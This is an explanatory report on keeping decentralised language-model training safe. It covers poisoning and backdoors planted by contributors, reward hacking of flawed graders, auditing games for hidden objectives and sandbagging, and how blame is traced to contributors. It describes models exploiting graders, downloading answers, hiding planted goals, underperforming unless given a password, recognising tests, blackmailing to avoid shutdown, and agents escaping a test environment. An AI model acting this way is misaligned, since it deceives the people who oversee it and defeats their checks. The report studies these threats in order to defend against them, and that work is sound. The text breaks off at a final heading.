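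Honest contributors can also look like outliers. Suppose the fifth contributor is the only one with data in Swahili and honestly sends a change of 4. That change affects the median no more than the 50 did, while a harmful change of 1.3 looks normal. *Bypassing Krum* notes that rules based on distance become less reliable when participants' data varies or the model has many weights, and both are true of most language-model projects. Projects often invite outsiders in order to collect varied data.

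Biswas and colleagues measured this problem with AlignIns, a filter that rejects adapters whose direction differs from the others'. It rejected between 34% and 37% of honest contributors' adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Their version rejected any adapter more than one standard deviation from the median. The farthest adapter is always at least that far away, so the filter rejected at least one adapter in almost every round, whether or not there was an attacker.

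Covenant-72B used a gentler rule that limited the size of each update. This kept varied contributions but did not screen out harmful updates of normal size.

### Validators who put up a deposit

FLock, a network with a blockchain-based payment system, has validators score each contributor's update. Contributors and validators both put up deposits, and a validator with a larger deposit has more influence on the score. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight simulated government agencies that jointly trained a 72-billion-parameter model, one of which tried to plant a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate reached about 90% within 40 rounds under three ordinary averaging methods, but stayed near zero for all 200 rounds under FLock.

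Two of the four researchers work for FLock.io, the company behind the network, and the paper is labelled as work in progress. The researchers compare FLock only with methods that have no defence, and they don't explain how the validators recognised a backdoor designed to leave ordinary test scores unchanged. The paper's more prominent claim, a 68% reduction in successful attacks, concerns attempts to trick the finished model with hostile prompts, not poisoned contributions.

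Under the payment rule, validators earn more when their scores are close to the group's weighted average, so a validator who is the only one to notice a backdoor would be paid less for reporting it. The rule rewards accuracy only if accurate validators have deposited most of the money.

### Reviewing preferences

Preferences are hard to review because each one is only a choice between two answers, and reasonable people often choose differently. Checking each dataset separately can also give false reassurance. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines that train a model on demonstrations and then on preferences. They poisoned a small share of one or both datasets to plant a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

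Poisoned demonstrations planted the backdoor, but clean preference training then reduced its success rate almost to zero. In the pipeline that used a reward model, poisoned preferences alone also had almost no effect. When both datasets contained poison, the backdoor worked. Clean preference training had apparently made the backdoor inactive without removing it. With direct preference optimization, splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two datasets worked better than putting it all in one, although a somewhat larger amount in the preferences alone was enough.

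A coordinator who tests one contributor's data while keeping everything else clean may therefore underestimate the danger. This matters for projects like OpenAssistant, where the same volunteers could write answers and rank them. The coordinator needs to know which contributors supplied data to more than one stage, which is hard to establish in a permissionless network because one contributor may use several keys.

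### Reviewing tasks and graders

A contributed grader deserves more scrutiny than a contributed answer, but its error rate is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Suppose a grader passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones. If the errors are random, the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the model still learns, but more slowly. Models vary in how many wrong verdicts they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the grader's verdicts on 40% of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

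Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment, a grader also rewarded wrong answers that contained a particular word. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct grader. A saboteur would presumably plant an error like this, and a reviewer testing the grader on ordinary answers might not see it.

Programs that compare an answer with a known solution err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Unit tests and judge models more often err by accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a judge model passed 33.6% of the wrong answers, while a rule-based checker passed none.

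*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 49 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs, by asking models to write patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. A grader that passes an audit may therefore fail a later one that uses a stronger model.

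Faulty tests have already affected training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train an open coding model. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of these checked for the exact input used in the test and handled it as a special case.

Repairing a grader can introduce new errors. A model wrote new tests to block the bad patches, but 61.9% of them also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge reported that seven faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Rajan therefore recommends running the code wherever that can settle the question. The execution checks on SWE-bench cost less than $15 in model use, so even a small network could afford them.

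*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) tested an automated loop in which one model attacks a grader and another repairs it. The loop reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on one benchmark, but only from 50% to 39% on another.

A simple precaution is to check how a useless answer scores. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a public environment, made for Prime Intellect's platform, in which a model must find faults in training jobs. In an early version, a program that only looked for keywords scored a perfect 1.000 because the prompts leaked the answers. After the developer fixed this, the same program scored 0.296.

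Even a thorough review before training can miss many problems. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments before using them, then checked the model's behaviour in them, usually every one to three days. During the run they made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories. In 60 environments, the model could see some form of the correct answer, often because an error message or the feedback on a failed attempt revealed it. In another environment, printing the word "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score.

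Fixing one flaw often led the model to exploit another. After the developers removed the solutions from one set of programming tasks, the model downloaded them from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also describes combining hostile testing before training with audits throughout it.

These flaws can affect a model's values as well as its skills. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave more widely, including by sabotaging work. The flawed environments could have this effect without a malicious author. A coordinator who accepts tasks from strangers therefore has to read rollouts throughout the run and test the finished model for habits that the review missed.

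## Testing the behaviour of the finished model

Anyone who has the finished model can test how it behaves, even without knowing who trained it or how. This is the most direct way to find out whether the model behaves well. Such tests measure common behaviour fairly accurately but often miss rare behaviour, and they are weakest against a contributor who has planted a behaviour and trained the model to hide it.

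### Refusals, honesty and values

In a refusal test, an auditor sends the model requests it should decline and counts how many the model answers. In an over-refusal test, the auditor sends harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program, and counts how many the model declines. An auditor needs both, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by declining everything, or on the second by answering everything. Hermes 4.3's high RefusalBench score is hard to interpret without both kinds of test.

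Honesty tests give the model an opportunity to mislead. An auditor might set a task that has no solution and see whether the model claims to have solved it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured how often models take covert actions, in which they deliberately withhold or distort information relevant to the task. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model was 13% before special training and 0.4% afterwards, though rare serious failures remained. Tests of values often use a fictional dilemma. In one well-known example, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has a chance to blackmail the engineer.

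Outsiders can run tests like these with only ordinary access to a model. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI's tests covered hallucination, scheming, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) and whether the model follows the right instructions when they conflict.

Red-teaming is more adaptive because a person or another model tries to provoke bad behaviour and changes tactics based on the answers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated red-teamer that found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models. A person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

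A model can also pass because it recognises the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a research talk, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had become much better at noticing them. A perfect score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their flaws, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what behaviour had been planted.

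*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it prompts did not. Access seems to have made the difference, but the sample is small and the teams may also have differed in skill.

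Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. They trained it in three stages:

1. It read invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. Preference training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. It also began to exploit five that the researchers had left out of this stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective.
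3. Further preference training taught it not to admit any of this under questioning.

After the third stage, even extensive prompting almost never produced a confession. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, so it's unclear whether an auditor would have understood it.

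Anthropic has also had AI agents play the original game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, they found it 42% of the time. Tools for searching the training data and interpreting the model's internals were key to winning. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents.

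*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
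| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the auditor had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated red-teamer | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked through prompts. This can be reconciled with the earlier finding about access if the training data is more useful to an auditor than the weights alone. Searching the data had been important in the original game, and none of these tools let the agent do it.

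The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received preference training against confessing. For those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A contributor could use the same training methods, so 22.2% is probably the more relevant figure for planned sabotage.

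### When the model doesn't hide, and when it does

Two other games show how much an audit's success depends on whether the model conceals its behaviour. In the easier one, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours.

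On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but its summary left them out and the average scores barely changed. Suppose 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is then 2.04, a rise nobody would notice. An auditor should therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts as well as the averages.

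*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a harder game in which the auditors faced an opposing team. It studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability. The opposing team trained five models, two of which did badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

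The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was less useful for telling the two groups apart. An auditor who needs to know how capable a model is can therefore train it briefly before testing, whether or not it is sandbagging. The method requires access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune, and it may work less well if the underperformance has a more complicated cause than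 a password.

Taylor and colleagues used only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so their results don't establish a general detection rate. Still, their game is the closest of these to a permissionless network, where the person who planted a behaviour may know exactly which tests the auditors will run.

### Comparing the model with its earlier versions

An auditor who has the base model can run every test on both it and the finished model, then compare the results. This separates what post-training changed from what the model already did. It would show, for example, whether INTELLECT-2's refusals come from Alibaba's earlier training.

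The comparison can also cover the models' internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method may work less well after long training on varied tasks, because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces.

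The best baseline for comparison is usually the last version of the model from before the contributions in question. In the sabotage game, even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5, so all five models would have looked suspicious compared with that release.

Checkpoints saved during the run can show when a behaviour appeared. If a run made 320 updates, as grail's did, and the coordinator kept a checkpoint after each, an auditor could find the first bad checkpoint in nine tests by repeatedly halving the range. This assumes that the behaviour persists once it appears. The attack may also have begun well before that checkpoint, because a planted behaviour can take time to appear, as the hidden refusals did in the CHORUS experiment.

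### Why random tests miss rare triggers

Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a model shows a behaviour on one prompt in a million, an auditor would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about ten times a day. If 10,000 tests find no failures, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

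Running more tests also means that a person or a program has to check more answers. If an automated judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, then 3 million tests produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases.

A deliberate backdoor is harder to find by testing than a failure that occurs once in a million prompts, because its author can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary prompts. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an auditor could try every one-token trigger on ten requests each in a million tests. There are 10 billion possible two-token triggers, so the same search would take 100 billion tests. The auditor would also have to include the right kind of request, because a backdoor that makes the model answer dangerous questions has no effect on harmless ones.

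Better search methods either get the model to reveal the trigger or don't require the auditor to know it. One of the *AuditBench* behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, apparently because its training examples had contained such users. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. CHORUS doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger, but it works only for refusals. No search method in these studies works for every trigger and every behaviour.

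### How little poison is enough

A backdoor doesn't need much data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

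The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A rule that limits each contributor to, say, 1% of the data would therefore offer little protection, because 1% of a large dataset is far more than 250 documents.

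Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, and gibberish is easier to teach than many harmful behaviours. In a smaller experiment closer to post-training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data mixed in. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed the problem. Souly and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

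Further clean training can weaken a backdoor but may not remove it. In an experiment that taught a model to switch from English to German, the effect faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that behaviour planted by one participant partly survived later safety training. Coordinators should therefore test for backdoors again after the last stage of training.

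### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Testing the finished model may be the only way to notice a trait that spreads as it did in Cloud and colleagues' experiment with owls and number sequences, published in July 2025. Before training the second model, the researchers discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, so a reader of the data would have found nothing suspicious.

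Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is much more fragile than it first appeared. In their experiments with open-weight models, the effect was strongest with LoRA adapters (the most common kind) of a certain size, weakened with smaller or larger ones, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It did not occur in Llama 3.1. Their explanation may not apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works.

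The result is only partly reassuring for training networks, since many contributors would send adapters. What an auditor finds can also depend on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in the test. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a model told to love wolves, with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, up to 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's normal system prompt. An auditor who used only the normal prompt would have missed the change.

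The system prompt worked much like a trigger here, though nobody had chosen it as one. Coordinators should therefore publish the system prompts used in training, and auditors should include them in their tests.

### How far good behaviour carries over

An auditor can test only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, so it matters whether good behaviour in the tests carries over to the other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using dilemmas like the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

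The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases so close to the test made the test less informative without making the model much safer, since its results on separate audits of other situations did not improve.

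Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, generalised better. About 3 million tokens of it improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model also did better on the separate audits. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, also helped, especially when combined with stories about well-behaved AIs. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

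It's less clear how long such improvements last. Kutasov and colleagues found that they survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AIs mostly disappeared after training in reasoning. On its more realistic tests, documents about aligned AIs gave similar results to documents about misaligned AIs. The two studies used different models and documents, which may explain the disagreement. In any case, a network of contributors that starts from a well-behaved model should repeat the safety tests after its own training, even if it trains only on mathematics.

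Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also expects auditors to learn less from reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. That would make access to a model's internals more valuable.

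If an open network publishes its safety tests, any contributor can supply training examples that resemble them, and the model may pass without being safer in other situations. But if the network keeps the tests private, outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the training data, so that auditors can look for such examples, and to let several independent auditors keep their own private tests.

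### Who gives the auditor access

Weights, data and computing power can partly substitute for one another in an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit and varied how much of each resource the networks had. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. Access to a single internal layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

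An auditor gets access at a company only if the company agrees. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

Both large laboratories have since offered evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact certain details, such as customer data and parts of the model's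 architecture.

OpenAI's arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire is narrower, and each organisation has its own subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, for instance, will look for gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI redact confidential information but not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

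In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist to settle what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

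An open network can avoid much of this by publishing its checkpoints, training data and logs. Any auditor could then have roughly the same access the successful team had in the hidden-objective game, without a contract or redactions, and other auditors could repeat the work. Auditors would still have to pay for the computing, and they might have nobody to ask why the coordinator made a certain choice.

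Getting someone to act on an audit is harder than carrying it out. If METR finds a serious problem at Anthropic, Anthropic's management can delay a release or retrain the model, and the public can see whether it does. Prime Intellect could have done the same for INTELLECT-2. In a swarm where each participant trains and releases a separate model, there may be nobody with a duty to act, even if an auditor publishes convincing evidence of a backdoor.

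## Tracing and penalising contributors who are known only by a key

When an audit finds a planted behaviour, the coordinator has to work out which contribution caused it and what to do about the contributor. In a permissionless network, both tasks start from a cryptographic key. A contributor signs each submission with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key sent exactly that file, but not who they were, whether they had bought or stolen the key, or how many other keys they hold.

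### What the records contain

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect kept a ledger of each worker's contributions. Jaghouar and colleagues say that every uploaded file also created an event on a blockchain. Each machine drew its questions from a reproducible seed, so an investigator could later work out which questions it should have answered. In grail, the rollouts and their proofs are public, and Templar Research streams the training logs live.

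Such records are useful only if someone keeps the contents. Many systems store just a hash of each file, which can confirm that a given text is the original but can't recover a lost one. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tried to trace a behaviour to individual rollouts, but the training logs held only hashes, so Nautiyal studied new answers generated from a saved checkpoint instead. One run had also silently resumed from an older attempt, mixing files from the two. Nautiyal found and excluded it by checking that every run had started fresh and had a full count of rollouts.

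Checkpoints matter as much as submissions. INTELLECT-2's relay servers deleted all but the last five checkpoints to save disk space, though the company may have kept others elsewhere. A full set of weights took 62 gigabytes, so 100 would fit on one large hard disk. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B as well as the final one.

Even with good records, an investigator has many possible sources to check. If a behaviour first appears after one step of INTELLECT-2, they have at least 4,096 rollouts to consider. One round of Covenant-72B combined updates from up to 20 participants.

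### Estimating the effect of one training stage

Attribution means estimating how far a contribution or training stage caused a behaviour. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect by comparing the finished model with the one that training would have produced without that stage's updates:

effect of stage S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here θ is the final set of weights, x is a test case and γ measures the behaviour, for instance as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain answer. If this logarithm is −1 with the stage and −3 without it, the effect is +2, so the stage made the answer about 7.4 times (e²) as likely.

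An investigator could measure this directly by retraining without the stage. To avoid that, Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from a record of the original run:

1. During training, the software saves the gradients and the optimiser's state at every step.
2. Afterwards, it takes the change that each step in the stage made to the weights and calculates how the later steps would have enlarged, shrunk or redirected it.
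3. It works out how much the resulting change in the final weights affects the behaviour, and adds up the results for all the steps in the stage.

In a simple test, a small network was trained to read handwritten digits, with a single 4 inserted at step 30 and no other 4s in the training data. The method gave that step by far the most credit for recognising 4s. It gave the same step a slightly negative score for recognising 9s, which look similar.

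In harder tests, they trained models in three stages on different data, retrained them leaving out one stage at a time, and compared the real effects with the estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates tracked the real effects perfectly.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (a Gemma 3 language model) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
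| Heart enlargement in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

They also prove an upper limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ · L · D² · e^(2ηΛn)

D is the total size of the stage's changes, η is the learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and n is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of the run. L depends on the model and the behaviour. Doubling D quadruples the limit, but n matters more because the limit grows exponentially with it. If 2ηΛ were 0.01, the exponential factor would be 2.7 after 100 steps and about 22,000 after 1,000. The real error can be far below the limit, but the formula suggests that early contributions to a long run are the hardest to judge. The results for photographs fit this pattern but those for X-rays don't, so the estimate for a late contribution may still be poor.

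The extra computation is acceptable for small models. When Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for language models with up to 410 million parameters, saving the records added 7% to 20% to the training time, and the analysis took about one and a half times as long as the training. They leave open whether the method would work on much larger models.

### Does it reach a single contributor?

Estimating the effect of skipping a training stage can isolate one contributor if that contributor's material fills whole training steps, because a stage can be any set of steps. But training networks usually mix contributors within a step, so skipping the step removes all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation with a backdoor in an image classifier. The scores clearly distinguished poisoned batches when each batch was either entirely poisoned or entirely clean, but they no longer separated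 bad material from good when the poison was spread over every batch. An attacker who knows this can try to avoid detection by including a little poison in each submission.

Covenant-72B might allow a finer version, because each participant sent a separate update and the network averaged them. An investigator could subtract one participant's share from the average and trace the effect of that change through later training. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the published method assumes a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which Covenant-72B's participants used.

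Even an accurate score would not show whether the contributor meant harm. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect other people's choices about data, labels and equipment.

### Influence estimates for reinforcement learning

Other methods score individual examples. TracIn, a common one, uses gradients to compare the direction in which an example pushed the weights with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. If the two directions are similar, the example gets a positive score for that step. TracIn then multiplies each step's score by the learning rate and adds up the results for every step that used the example.

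Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model writes its own training data. A bad rollout in round 10 changes the model, which then writes different rollouts in round 11. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, argue that estimates which ignore this effect on later rollouts can be badly wrong, with errors that may compound exponentially over many rounds. They therefore estimate a rollout's influence only within the round that used it. Removing the rollouts scored as most harmful sped up training and improved its results, so the method is useful for cleaning data during a run, but it doesn't trace a behaviour in the finished model back through hundreds of rounds.

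Nautiyal tested whether such estimates identify the right rollouts when the cause is known. The experiment used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A few demonstrations introduced the habit. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

The bonus strengthened the habit. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

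The influence estimates mostly identified the steps in which the model learned anything at all. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest were among the rewarded ones, compared with 9% for a random choice. Nautiyal got much the same result by ranking steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the behaviour. Among the steps in which the model learned something, neither method did noticeably better than chance.

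Scoring rollouts one at a time was no more dependable. Nautiyal measured how often the method ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it, after controlling for fluency. Guessing would give 50%. Three runs with identical settings gave 49%, 62% and 63%, and the second run's score fell from 62% to 53% when its model generated a new set of answers. An investigator who had done only one of these analyses could have concluded either that the method beat guessing or that it did not. Looking only at the tokens that carried the behaviour gave more consistent results, but the test covered a single made-up word.

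No network should confiscate a deposit on this kind of evidence. If the behaviour involves recognisable wording, searching the saved rollouts for that wording is simpler and probably more accurate. Otherwise, the safest approach is to use influence scores to identify suspect contributions, then restore an earlier checkpoint and retrain without them. In reinforcement learning, the coordinator also has to regenerate the later rollouts, which will vary by chance, so it should repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

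### When either of two contributors would have been enough

Retraining without one contributor can also give a misleading answer. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and Ana and Ben each supply 250. If the coordinator retrains without one of them, the other's documents still plant the backdoor. Each therefore gets a score of zero, although together they supplied all the poisoned documents.

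The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It adds the contributors in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, then Ana | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The two halves add up to the whole backdoor. But Ana and Ben would also get half each if they had supplied 125 documents apiece and the backdoor had needed both sets. The Shapley value alone therefore doesn't show whether one contributor could have done the damage without the other.

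Assigning blame by key can also mislead when one person holds several keys. If Ana sends 250 documents from each of nine keys and Ben sends 250 from one, each key gets a tenth of the blame. A coordinator who investigates only keys with at least a fifth of the blame would investigate nobody, although Ana is responsible for nine-tenths of it.

Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) notes that the number of retrainings doubles with each additional item, which is why it compares gradients instead. Twenty contributors would require more than a million retrainings. Retraining without any of the suspects and then adding each one back alone takes only 21 runs for 20 suspects. This test would identify both Ana and Ben if each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor on their own, but it would miss them if the backdoor needed both contributions.

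### Evictions, bans and deposits

Networks impose most penalties automatically after a failed check, without trying to trace any of the model's behaviour to a contributor. In INTELLECT-2, one rejected file was enough for eviction and slashing. Grail imposes a milder penalty, a ban of two hours, or about 20 training windows.

Inference.net, which runs models for customers but doesn't train them, has been testing a penalty system with tokens that have no monetary value. According to its *network security* documentation page, designated authorities can halt some of an operator's activities while they investigate, and slash the operator's stake for severe violations. A training network could use a similar pause when the only evidence is an influence score. The system never confiscates tokens that other people have lent to an operator. This protects the lenders, but an operator with one token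 of their own and 99 borrowed ones risks losing only one.

Someone also needs the authority to impose a penalty, and it isn't always clear who has it. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind grail and Covenant-72B, said it was leaving Bittensor because the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, had suspended payments to its projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denies being able to suspend them. If the company and Steeves disagree about who controls payments, an anonymous miner with a complaint may not know whom to ask.

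### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a network checks a share q of all files and every check gives the right result. A cheat gains g from a file that escapes and loses a deposit S if the network catches them. On average, cheating loses money if

qS > (1 − q)g

With q = 5%, the deposit must exceed 0.95g / 0.05, or 19 times the gain. Checking 20% of files lowers this to four times the gain, and checking half lowers it to an amount equal to the gain. The condition also covers someone who cheats on every file until caught, because with 5% of files checked they would get away with 19 files on average before losing the deposit.

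The deposit must be larger if checks miss some of the cheating they examine. In one test with 4-bit models, TOPLOC caught only 62%. At that rate, the effective q falls to 3.1% and the deposit must exceed about 31 times the gain.

False alarms make large deposits unfair. Suppose the network checks 5% of files, wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones it checks, and confiscates the whole deposit after one failure. A contributor who honestly submits 1,000 files has a 39% chance of losing the deposit. A network with this rule, as INTELLECT-2 apparently had, needs checks that almost never reject honest work. Grail's short bans suit less reliable checks better, because a mistake costs the miner only two hours' income.

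### When the gain lies outside the network

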